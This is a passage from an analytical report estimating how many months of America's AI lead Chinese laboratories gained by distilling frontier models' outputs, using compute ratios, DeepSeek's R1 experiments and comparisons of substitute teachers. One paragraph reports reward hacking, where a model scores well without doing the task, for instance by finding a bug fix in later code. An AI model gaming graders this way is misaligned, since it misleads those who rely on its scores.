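The conversion uses effective compute, which is computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, so that better methods count as more computation. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and the follower has 1/R as much as the leader. The follower is then where the leader was when the leader's effective compute was R times smaller. Growing by a factor of R takes ln(R)/ln(g) years, so

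months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 16 times the compute to be worth 13 months, g must be 16^(12/13), or about 13. At that rate, 6.5 months corresponds to a factor of 13^(6.5/12), or about four, which agrees with the statement by 80,000 Hours that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Because the conversion is logarithmic, each fourfold increase in compute is worth the same number of months. A fourfold saving from distillation therefore closes half of a sixteenfold gap at any growth rate g, since 4 × 4 = 16. The number of months that half represents depends on g.

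The table's values come from the formula. The last column is the lag that a sixteenfold gap would produce minus Epoch's average observed lag of seven months.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag from a sixteenfold gap (months) | Value of a fourfold saving (months) | Sixteenfold lag minus seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 20.7 | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| 13x | 13.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| 15x | 12.3 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
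| 30x | 9.8 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| 80x | 7.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 |

Epoch AI's long-run estimates are that the compute used to train frontier models grows by a factor of four to five a year, and that pretraining efficiency improves by a factor of about three. Multiplying these gives 12 to 15 a year, which supports a rate near 13. IFP may have used rates of this size, although neither account says so. Stanford's 2025 AI Index also found that training compute outside China grew fivefold a year, according to The Independent's *China rapidly closing gap in race to human-level AI, report says*.

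The choice between 5x and 15x is partly a choice of counterfactual. At 15x, the follower has less compute than the leader but uses the leader's current methods. At 5x, only the amount of compute matters, which would be right if the follower's methods were as old as the frontier models it matches. A laboratory that lost access to new American methods as well as American outputs might therefore be about 21 months behind, compared with IFP's 13 months for a follower that still learns new methods quickly.

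Higher rates come from estimates of catch-up algorithmic progress, which is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that someone has already reached. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that this compute could fall as much as sixtyfold a year. The post's data imply that costs fell 16 to 26 times a year for some capability levels. A reader replied that the post overestimated catch-up progress, but that the usual estimate of threefold a year was too low.

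Combining a sixteenfold fall with fivefold growth in compute gives the 80x in the table. At that rate, the difference in compute alone would put China 7.6 months behind. This is close to the lag Epoch observes, so distillation would have erased almost none of the lead. However, rates measured from benchmark scores may already include the effect of distillation, since it is one way later developers reach an old level with less compute. Using such a rate to describe a world without distillation would make the counterfactual lag too short.

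The follower's growth rate also matters, because losing a fourfold compute saving delays the follower by the time it needs to increase its effective compute fourfold. According to Stanford figures reported by The Independent, the training compute of the top ten Chinese language models grew only threefold a year from late 2021. If efficiency also improved threefold a year, their effective compute would grow ninefold a year. The saving would then be worth 7.6 months, compared with 6.1 months at a growth rate of 15x a year. Analysts who use the leader's rate assume that the follower grows equally fast.

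### What DeepSeek's experiments measured

DeepSeek published the R1 distillation experiments in its January 2025 paper on the model. The students were six existing open-weight models: four Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and two Llama models from Meta, with 8 billion and 70 billion. DeepSeek trained each student to imitate about 800,000 examples. Around 600,000 were worked solutions to reasoning problems, and the rest covered other tasks, such as writing and answering factual questions. DeepSeek did not run RL on the students afterwards, although it expected that this would improve them substantially.

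DeepSeek also ran RL directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps to test whether it could learn as much without a teacher. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt.

| Test | 32B model with RL | 32B model distilled from R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
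| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model did better on all four tests. Even the distilled seven-billion-parameter student scored 55.5% on AIME, beating the much larger model trained with RL alone. The improvement from 14.6% to 45.8% that the Hindustan Times article mentions comes from a later study and compares a student's scores before and after distillation, so it does not show how well the student would have done with RL.

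To calculate a compute saving, which none of these scores measures, DeepSeek would have had to continue RL until the 32-billion-parameter model reached 72.6% and compare the compute each method used. RL might never have got the model to that score. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained this way may need enormous computing power and still fall short of distilled ones. It also thought progress beyond the existing frontier would still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL. IFP must have made a further assumption to get from these results to a fourfold saving, but that assumption doesn't appear in the published accounts.

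Adding up the skipped steps gives a far smaller number. DeepSeek later reported that training R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, on top of about 2.8 million for V3, the model it started from. A laboratory that had its own V3 and skipped all the R1 training would have saved 5% of the total. At a growth rate of 13x a year, that equals about a week. This calculation leaves out failed experiments, but they would have had to use a great deal of compute to bring the saving close to fourfold.

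The Hindustan Times article reports that RL and related techniques now take more than half of American firms' compute. A follower that could skip half of its compute could do twice as much with the same total, which is worth 3.2 months at 13x per year. R1 dates from when RL used relatively little compute, so a calibration based on it may understate what a follower saves by skipping RL today.

### Whether the result applies to a near-frontier student

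DeepSeek had unusually good access to R1 when it distilled the model. It could read R1's complete reasoning, generate as many solutions as it wanted and discard the bad ones. A follower that queries a rival's model has to pay for each attempt and may receive only a final answer and a summary of the reasoning. Each example would then contain less information, so the follower would probably save less compute from the same number of examples.

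The students were also far weaker than R1 when they started. In the earlier example, a student that solved one problem in 200 needed 100 times as many attempts as a teacher that solved one in two. A student close to the frontier might solve one problem in three while the teacher solves two in three, so it would need only twice as many attempts for each success. The saving could still be large on the hardest problems, which only the teacher can solve, but these are a small part of the total. According to the Hindustan Times article, matching the capabilities of frontier models also takes far more data than DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

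In DeepSeek's tests, the advantage of distillation over RL varied widely between subjects. It was 25.6 points on AIME, 17 on programming, seven on science and less than three on MATH-500, where both models scored close to the maximum. Mathematics problems have short, checkable answers, and one solution can teach a method that applies to many others. The experiments did not cover long tasks with software tools, which were among the main targets of the distillation campaigns Anthropic reported in 2026. Distillation might save more on those tasks, because trial and error over hundreds of steps is slow and expensive, or it might save less, because a student model that only imitates may not learn to recover from its own mistakes.

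The RL result may have been low for a model of that size. In March 2025, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size trained mainly through RL, and reported a score of 79.5% on AIME 2024, higher than DeepSeek's distilled student and almost equal to R1. Alibaba first gave the model some training to prepare it for RL and did not say where the data came from, so another model may have written part of it. Still, QwQ-32B's score fits the view in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled data is mostly a starting point for RL. If that view is right, the gap between 47.0% and 72.6% overstates what a competent laboratory would lose without a teacher.

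These differences could raise or lower the saving, but most suggest it would be smaller for a near-frontier student than for DeepSeek's students. At 13x per year, a 1.5-fold saving converts to 1.9 months and an eightfold saving to 9.7 months. Without an experiment that uses a large student and a rival's model as the teacher, the R1 results can't narrow this range much.

### Which compute ratio to use

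ChinaTalk describes the ratio of 16 in IFP's estimate as the compute available to the top American laboratories compared with the Chinese ones, while 80,000 Hours describes it as the computing power of the United States compared with that of China. These ratios may differ because national totals include chips that banks, universities and cloud companies use for work unrelated to frontier models.

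Other national figures differ greatly from 16. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that found the United States controlled about 74% of the world's computing capacity. China could have had at most the other 26%, so the American advantage was at least 2.8 times. The true ratio must be higher because other countries also own chips, but it would reach 16 only if China had less than 5% of the world's capacity.

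Ratios of chip production are much larger. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Feith's *AI American Dream* cites IFP's 2026 estimates of 6.89 million chips for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for the Chinese company Huawei, in equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip, which makes American production 43 to 111 times Huawei's. Even on very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's output, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* expected the company to produce only about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026, a ratio of about 25.

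Domestic chip production is a poor guide to the compute that Chinese laboratories can use now, because they also buy, smuggle and rent American chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. The Institute for Progress found that previous generations of chips were used to train frontier models for roughly four years, so a laboratory's capacity depends on several years of purchases.

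An analyst could also compare individual companies, since they are the ones that train models. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The ratio is larger for either laboratory alone, but it would be smaller for a large Chinese technology company such as Alibaba.

This table converts the ratios into months at a growth rate of 13x a year. The conversion is arithmetic and assumes each ratio applies to training compute.

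| Comparison | American advantage | Implied lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of global capacity, from Just Security | at least 2.8x | at least 4.9 |
| Anthropic against MiniMax and Zhipu combined, from Epoch AI | over 10x | over 10.8 |
| IFP's ratio, from ChinaTalk | 16x | 13.0 |
| Nvidia against Huawei in 2026, from the Council on Foreign Relations | 25x | 15.1 |
| National chip production, from 80,000 Hours | 50x | 18.3 |
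| American production against Huawei's in 2026, from Feith | 43x to 111x | 17.6 to 22.0 |

How each country divides its compute can matter as much as the total. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes that China would pool almost all its compute, while the United States would pool very little. Suppose the United States has 16 units of compute, split equally among four companies, and China has one unit. If China gives the whole unit to a single project, each American company has four times as much compute as that project, which implies a lead of 6.5 months. If five Chinese laboratories share the unit equally, each American company has 20 times as much as each laboratory, which implies a lead of 14 months.

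A laboratory divides its compute among models, experiments and customers. Heim argued in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (April 2025) that export controls affect China's total compute more than they affect any single training run. A follower can put a larger share of its chips into its best model and serve fewer customers. If it devotes 45% of its compute to that model while the leader devotes 15% to its own, the leader's sixteenfold advantage in total compute becomes a 5.3-fold advantage in compute for the best model. The implied lag at 13x is then 7.8 months, less than one month longer than Epoch's average observed lag.

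## Research effort saved and other ways of learning from the leader

Distillation can save people's work as well as compute. To train a model, a laboratory needs examples for it to imitate, tasks for it to practise on, and a recipe that sets the stages of training and the data for each. Producing these takes skilled staff a long time, and a rival's outputs can replace part of their work. A follower can also learn from the leader without those outputs, by reading its papers, hiring its staff or buying from its suppliers. An analyst who attributes the months saved in these other ways to distillation will overstate how much of the lead distillation erased.

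### What work a rival's outputs replace

Demonstrations, which are worked examples of a task done well, are the easiest to replace. American laboratories pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to find experts in fields like mathematics, medicine and finance, who solve tasks and write down their reasoning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* describes this as distilling from humans, which is slower and more expensive than distilling from a model.

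Tasks for reinforcement learning are harder to replace. A task consists of instructions and a grader, the program or model that scores each attempt. Many tasks also need an environment, the software in which the model acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping website. A rival's model can write instructions and act as a grader. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against written criteria, according to the Anthropic disclosure that Interconnects discusses. But a transcript of Claude completing a task doesn't contain the environment or a reliable grader.

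Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and startups that build environments. The interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the fix for a bug in a later version of the code. One founder said that removing such loopholes takes many rounds of checking, and a follower has to do that work whether or not it distils.

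The follower still has to work out both the network design and the training recipe by experiment. Interconnects notes that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, for reasons that researchers find hard to predict, and calls their use "fundamentally a research problem". Distillation therefore also requires new experiments.

### Units of research effort

An analyst could measure the saving in researcher-months, experiments avoided or money not spent on data. None of these converts directly into calendar time, and Interconnects doubts that the benefit of distillation will be easy to measure as a time gap.

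Researchers can work in parallel, so the time that a saving is worth depends on how many of them there are. Suppose a project includes two months of work that has to happen in sequence and 48 researcher-months that the staff can divide among themselves. With n researchers, the project takes

2 + 48/n months

so 12 researchers need six months and 48 researchers need three. If a rival's outputs remove 24 of the researcher-months, the team of 12 finishes two months earlier, while the team of 48 finishes only half a month earlier. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. The same saving in effort may therefore be worth more months to DeepSeek than it would be to a large American laboratory.

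The time that distillation saves on experiments depends on how many chips a laboratory has. Forty week-long experiments take one week if the laboratory can run them all at once, and ten weeks if it can run only four at a time. If distillation makes half of them unnecessary, the laboratory with plenty of chips saves no time and the one with few chips saves five weeks. Skipping those experiments also saves compute, and an analyst who has already converted that compute into months would count the same benefit twice by adding the five weeks.

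Money is the easiest unit to observe. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, so 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million. The company Mechanize estimates that training on a task takes $2,400 of compute, which would add about $24 million. But a laboratory with enough money may still have to wait. One founder said experts were fairly easy to find, and the main bottleneck was managing them and keeping quality high as the number of tasks grew.

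Chinese laboratories may have to wait longer for data, because China has no mature industry of data suppliers. Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of the leading laboratories there, describes a team that had tried Chinese vendors and found the data too poor to be worth the time. For that team, distillation probably saved more time than the price of the data would suggest. The newsletter's author expected laboratories inside large technology companies to depend on distillation less, since they can train on usage data from the rest of the company. They may still do more of it, however. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, one of the largest of these companies, of collecting 151 million messages from Claude. ChinaTalk compares this with 16 million for the three independent laboratories that Anthropic named in February.

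### Drafting

ChinaTalk takes its term "drafting" from cycling, where a rider close behind another can keep up with less effort because there is less wind resistance. Besides distillation, drafting includes published methods, talk among researchers, espionage, and training data that gets cheaper with time. ChinaTalk treats access to American chips separately.

A follower that adopts a published method does not have to try the alternatives that failed. Followers also learn from one another. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Z.ai had adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computation a model needs to relate the parts of a long text to each other.

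Staff who change employer take unpublished knowledge with them. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned to China from the United States. Most of their peers have stayed. In research cited by Qian, 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. She puts pay at Chinese laboratories at roughly an eighth of the American level. Epoch AI finds a smaller gap for early-career researchers, who earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, adjusted for purchasing power. The low number of returnees limits how much labour China gains this way, but it is a poor measure of the ideas that reach China, because one person can bring back a method that took a team a year to find.

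A follower also benefits from knowing that a result is possible. A source familiar with DeepSeek told AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, that the company would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. ChatGPT convinced DeepSeek's chief executive that language models were worth pursuing. He could have learned about ChatGPT from the news, so no restriction on the use of its outputs would have kept him from reaching that conclusion.

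Finally, a follower can wait for training data to become cheaper. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites off-the-record industry sources who said a frontier lab might pay about $10 million for a dataset and one or two months of exclusive use, after which Chinese labs could buy part of it for $1 million to $2 million. The newsletter did not verify these figures. But two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so a discount for waiting is plausible.

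On this view, "months behind" is the time a follower needs to obtain the data and train on it, which can overstate the lag because the leader has to train on the data too. If the leader has exclusive access for two months and each laboratory needs three months to train, the leader finishes after three months and the follower after five, so the lag is two months. The lag would be longer if the follower bought the data only after seeing the leader's finished model.

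#### AlphaFold 2 and the first reasoning models

Epoch AI uses two cases to show how quickly others can reconstruct an innovation. In one, academics rebuilt AlphaFold 2 within seven months. They knew its general design, but not the exact architecture, the training methods or the loss functions (the formulas that measure a model's errors during training). The AlphaFold 2 paper with those details came out on 15 July 2021, the same day as their own. Their system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half as much compute. Since RoseTTAFold was less accurate, seven months is a minimum for the lag at equal capability.

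The other case is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for o1. This case is weaker evidence for spillovers, meaning knowledge that reaches other companies without them paying for the research, because OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning. If the accusation is true, distillation partly explains R1's short lag. Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Even if the rumour is true, the Chinese laboratories might have needed much longer, because they had far less compute than Anthropic.

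Epoch AI doubts that spillovers can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not replaced their experiments. Leaders also learn from followers, particularly when followers publish their models, which reduces the followers' relative gain.

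Spillovers could fail this test and still matter a great deal. IFP's estimate implies a growth rate of 13x a year. At that rate, a tenfold shortage of compute puts the follower 10.8 months behind. A method that made only the follower twice as efficient would reduce that lag by 3.2 months, about half of what IFP attributes to distillation.

ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth a bit more than the 6.5 months IFP attributes to distillation. In its hypothetical example, one of two identical labs waits a few months and buys the same datasets and environments for a tenth of the price. That lab gets the same training results and can spend the savings elsewhere. Model theft and early news of research techniques would add to the benefit. But ChinaTalk's own totals put drafting at about seven months, which leaves only about half a month for all channels other than distillation combined.

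### The remainder problem

80,000 Hours attributes the whole difference between the 13-month lead predicted from compute alone and the observed 6.5-month lead to distillation. That leaves none of the difference to be explained by other channels, talented researchers or more efficient methods. Chan told the House committee that distillation campaigns "do not fully explain" the progress of Chinese laboratories. He listed efficiency improvements, smuggled chips and compute abroad among the other likely causes.

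If the contributions simply add up, then

13 − 6.5 = distillation + other channels + the follower's advantage in efficiency

where each term is in months and the last is negative if the follower is less efficient than the leader. The table shows what remains for distillation under invented values for the other two terms, again at 13x a year.

| Other channels (months) | Follower's own efficiency compared with the leader's | Left for distillation (months) |
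|---|---|---|
| 0 | equal | 6.5 |
| 3 | equal | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 times as high (1.9 months gained) | 1.6 |
| 3 | half as high (3.2 months lost) | 6.7 |

IFP's figure could therefore be right even if the other channels matter, but only if the follower has a disadvantage that roughly offsets them, perhaps fewer staff or worse data. Neither published account of the estimate mentions such a disadvantage.

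Alternatively, the 13 months may already account for some of the other channels, since a conversion at 13x a year assumes that the follower uses the leader's current methods. The figure would then already include the effects of papers, conversations and returning staff. The 6.5 months would be divided only between distillation and channels that supply something other than methods, such as cheaper datasets. But then 13 months could not also be the lag of a follower that has lost every channel. The 21 months for a laboratory restricted to old methods would be closer to that lag, and ChinaTalk's 13 to 14 months without drafting would be far too low.

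### Whether poorer laboratories have better algorithms

Analysts discuss efficiency more than any other rival explanation. ChinaTalk dismisses it with an argument from Epoch AI, which sees little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to discover better methods faster. Testing a new method takes a lot of compute, and richer laboratories can pay more for talent. Google and OpenAI, which both have ample compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Some innovations also bring larger gains in larger training runs, which favours laboratories with more chips.

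Chan's testimony makes the best case for the other side. He argues that the shortage of chips has forced Chinese laboratories to make efficiency central to their research. His examples include models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, forms of attention that need less compute, and less precise number formats. Most of these reduce the compute needed to run a model. They also reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate its own attempts, and Interconnects reports that this generation uses most of the compute. Interconnects says Chinese laboratories are probably slightly more efficient out of necessity, but that it is misleading to claim they are substantially more efficient.

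Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, provide data for a test. They collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with their training compute c and their score y on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect, ν, captures how much better one developer's models score than others with the same compute from the same period. Dividing ν by β gives a compute factor

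M = 10^(ν/β)

which is how many times as much compute a small developer would need for the same score. With β = 0.789 and ν = 0.282, DeepSeek's factor is 2.3. The other factors and the ranges in the table come from applying the same formula to the published coefficients, with the ranges covering one standard error of ν on either side.

| Developer | Developer effect ν | Compute factor M | Range |
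|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2.3 | 1.2 to 4.4 |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 0.667 | 7.0 | 3.9 to 12.5 |
| 01.AI (Chinese) | 1.071 | 22.8 | 14.3 to 36.2 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 8.7 | 1.2 to 60 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10.5 | 1.4 to 79 |

The Chinese developers have no common advantage. 01.AI's central estimate is above both American ones, while Qwen's and DeepSeek's are below. The ranges for OpenAI and Anthropic are so wide that their order could easily be different, partly because neither company publishes its training compute, so Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates. Among the larger half of major developers' models, OpenAI and Anthropic came out ahead of all three Chinese developers, and OpenAI was about four times as efficient as DeepSeek. The standard errors are again large, but there is no evidence here that better algorithms explain how China keeps up at the frontier.

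The same result is also hard to reconcile with a large effect of distillation. Mertens and colleagues count teacher models as part of a developer's efficiency, along with good data and engineering. If Chinese laboratories had already been saving a factor of four by distilling, this should have made their compute factors four times as high. Either the saving was smaller, or these laboratories would have been much less efficient than American ones without it. However, the study excludes reasoning models and ends in March 2025, before the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026, so it cannot rule out a larger saving since then.

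### Dividing the credit between channels

The equation for the remainder holds only if the channels' contributions add up. But channels that supply the same knowledge overlap, so each contributes less when the other is available. The following invented example has only two channels, distillation and purchased data.

| Channels open to the follower | Lag (months) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 13 |
| Distillation only | 8 |
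| Purchased data only | 8 |
| Both | 6.5 |

Distillation saves five months if it comes first, reducing the lag from 13 months to eight, but only 1.5 months if the follower already buys data, reducing the lag from eight months to 6.5. Together, distillation and buying data save 6.5 months. Crediting each with five months would give a total of ten, which is too high, while crediting each with 1.5 would leave 3.5 months unexplained.

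The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, solves this by averaging over every order in which the channels could open. Two channels have two possible orders, so distillation gets

½ × (13 − 8) + ½ × (8 − 6.5) = 3.25 months

Purchased data also gets a share of 3.25 months, and the two shares add up to exactly 6.5 months. With three channels, the analyst would have to average six orders and would need to know the lag for all eight combinations of open and closed channels. Mertens and colleagues use the same method to divide the differences in models' scores among compute, shared progress and developers.

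The Shapley value suits the historical question of how much credit distillation should get for the 6.5 months that the follower gained from both channels. In the example, distillation's share is 3.25 months. A policymaker who wants to know what would happen if distillation stopped while the market for data stayed open should use 1.5 months. The lead erased, as defined at the start, is also 1.5 months, because it compares what happened with a world in which only distillation was missing. The five-month figure would matter to a policymaker who had already closed the market for data.

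Averaging can hide whether channels substitute for each other or depend on each other. AI Proem describes laboratories that distil a model and then buy a smaller dataset to improve it. Suppose either step alone would reduce the lag only from 13 months to 12, while both together still reduce it to 6.5. Distillation's Shapley value is again 3.25 months, but stopping it would now add 5.5 months to the lag.

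Khan's estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation is an answer to the policy question. For a follower 6.5 months behind, it implies a lag of nearly 13 months even if every other channel stays open. If the channels can replace each other, as in the table, the lag would rise to only eight months.

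## What the follower would have used instead of frontier outputs

A laboratory without access to a rival's outputs would still have a student model, a budget and a list of skills to improve, and it would look for other training data. An estimate that leaves this out compares distillation with doing nothing, so it overstates how much of the lead distillation erased. The right comparison is with a follower that uses the best substitutes it can get.

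A follower has five main substitutes, which it can combine.

| Substitute | Main cost | Main source of delay | Skills it covers best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight teachers | Compute to run them | Little, if a good teacher already exists | Mathematics, short coding problems, general instructions |
| The laboratory's own models | Compute, including many discarded attempts | Training the teacher first | Skills that an older or larger model already has |
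| Human-written data | Experts' pay | Recruiting, writing and checking | Specialist knowledge and new kinds of task |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards | Compute and environments | Building environments and graders | Tasks with checkable answers |
| User data from other products | Cleaning and selecting | Little for a company that owns the products | Images, video and everyday requests |

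### Open-weight teachers

The best-documented cases come from American developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, points out that an American laboratory can therefore lawfully learn from a Chinese open-weight model, but not from GPT or Claude.

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, did this with Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. The company did its own pretraining, on 45 trillion tokens. It then began post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent, by fine-tuning Inkling on examples written by open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This fine-tuning used a small fraction of the compute. Most of the compute went into RL, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts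 at tasks. The percentage scores below come from the company's own comparison.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 (teacher) | Inkling (student) | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 95.8 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions) | 29.4 | 29.7 | 53.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 50.7 | 54.3 | 80.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 51.3 | 63.8 | 84.6 |

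Inkling beat its teacher, Kimi K2.5, on all seven agentic benchmarks in the comparison, contrary to Interconnected's claim that a distilled model can never be more capable than its teacher. But Inkling was still more than 20 points behind Claude Fable 5 on both coding tests in the table. Without a second version of Inkling trained on Claude's outputs, nobody can say how much of that gap a frontier teacher would have closed. Thinking Machines also had Nvidia's GB300 systems, and a follower with fewer chips might not be able to do as much RL.

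The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, relied more heavily on open-weight teachers. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes about 2.25 million fine-tuning examples for the reasoning version of its 32-billion-parameter model. Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote most of the mathematics and coding solutions, and DeepSeek-R1 answered the chat and safety questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote tests to check the code, so the team still used a closed American model for one job. The resulting model performed nearly as well as Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which Alibaba had trained on six times as many tokens. Whether the Chinese teachers count as a substitute depends on whether they were themselves distilled from American models.

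The compute needed to run an open-weight teacher can be small. Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, and Inkling uses 41 billion of its parameters at a time. A teacher of that size would need

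2 × 41 billion × 400 billion ≈ 3.3 × 10²² operations

to write 400 billion tokens. This is less than 1% of the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for training R1.

The real cost is higher, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does and developers discard many of the outputs. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects that the team spent millions of GPU-hours on synthetic data. If a follower could no longer generate its data on a rival's chips, it could pay another company to run an open-weight teacher. American cloud platforms already sell access to models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, according to CNAS.

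### Does a weaker teacher produce a weaker student?

Several experiments suggest that a stronger teacher does not always produce a stronger student, so replacing Claude with a model several months behind it might not hold the follower back. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compares open-weight teachers while keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. R1 was a stronger model than QwQ-32B, beating it by 8% on graduate-level science questions and by 23% on a test based on Indian engineering entrance exams. Yet students of QwQ-32B did better than students of R1, by an average of 1.9% in code and 2.6% in mathematics.

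*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) pairs various teacher models with various student models. Teachers with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters were often worse teachers than QwQ-32B. A teacher could also be too weak, as when a four-billion-parameter model taught a 14-billion-parameter one. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS often gave poor results with students from other model families, perhaps because its reasoning style was unfamiliar to them. A Chinese laboratory might therefore lose less than expected by replacing an American teacher with one from its own model family.

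The same holds for agentic tasks. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, ran more than 100 experiments on training data for agents and found that the strongest model on benchmarks is not always the best teacher. The choice of tasks made the largest difference. The researchers compared 95 task sources, usually with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-4.7 as the teacher. The student solved 32% of a set of SWE-Bench Verified problems after training on tasks from the best source, and none after training on tasks from the worst. A follower therefore has to find good tasks whichever teacher it uses.

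Other results favour strong teachers. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compares summary writing with two teachers of the same size, only one of which was a reasoning model. The stronger teacher scored 88.6 on a checklist, and its student scored 75.1. The weaker teacher scored 68.8, and its student scored 56.9, which was no better than a model without any distillation. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) reports that stronger teachers such as GPT-4 generally helped a capable eight-billion-parameter student more, while students with three billion parameters or fewer sometimes learned better from weaker teachers. If this pattern continues at larger sizes, a near-frontier student would gain more from a frontier teacher than the small students in most of these experiments did.

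Unlike stronger closed models, open-weight teachers let the follower see their full reasoning and token probabilities. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) shows why this can matter. Its method uses the teacher's token-level preferences during the student's RL, which is impossible if an API returns only text. The paper also compares two teachers with almost identical accuracy (58.98% and 58.92%), one of which had learned to reason more briefly. Using the brief teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%, probably because it left out steps the student needed. A closed model that returns only a summary of its reasoning may be a worse teacher for the same reason.

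### The laboratory's own models

The French company Mistral distilled its Ministral 3 family from its own larger models. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher in pretraining than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, but that the students benefited from the more capable Medium 3.1 in post-training. Since followers mostly want frontier outputs for post-training, the post-training result gives some support to the view that a strong teacher is worth having.

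A laboratory has no stronger model of its own to teach its best one, but an older model may still help. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) finds that teachers weaker than the student can be useful in pretraining, and that stronger teachers do not always give better results. The Allen Institute used its previous model, OLMo 2, to write questions about long documents for training Olmo 3.

The model can also teach itself. The laboratory has it attempt each problem many times, keeps the correct solutions and trains on them, a method known as rejection sampling. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct solution in n attempts is

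1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If it succeeds on only 0.1% of attempts, the chance is 6%, and the laboratory would need about 3,300 attempts to raise it to 96%. Rejection sampling is therefore a poor substitute for a stronger teacher on the hardest problems.

Moonshot built a larger system for producing its own agentic data. *Kimi K2* (2025), its report on an earlier model, describes software that creates tools, tasks and verified examples of agents completing them. Moonshot combined this with RL in which the model also judged its own answers. Kimi K2 scored 65.8% on SWE-Bench Verified. But Anthropic, in the disclosure discussed by Interconnects, accuses Moonshot of conducting 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, aimed at agentic reasoning, coding and computer use. If the accusation is correct, Moonshot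 expected Claude's outputs to add something to its own data, or at least to be cheaper.

### Human-written data

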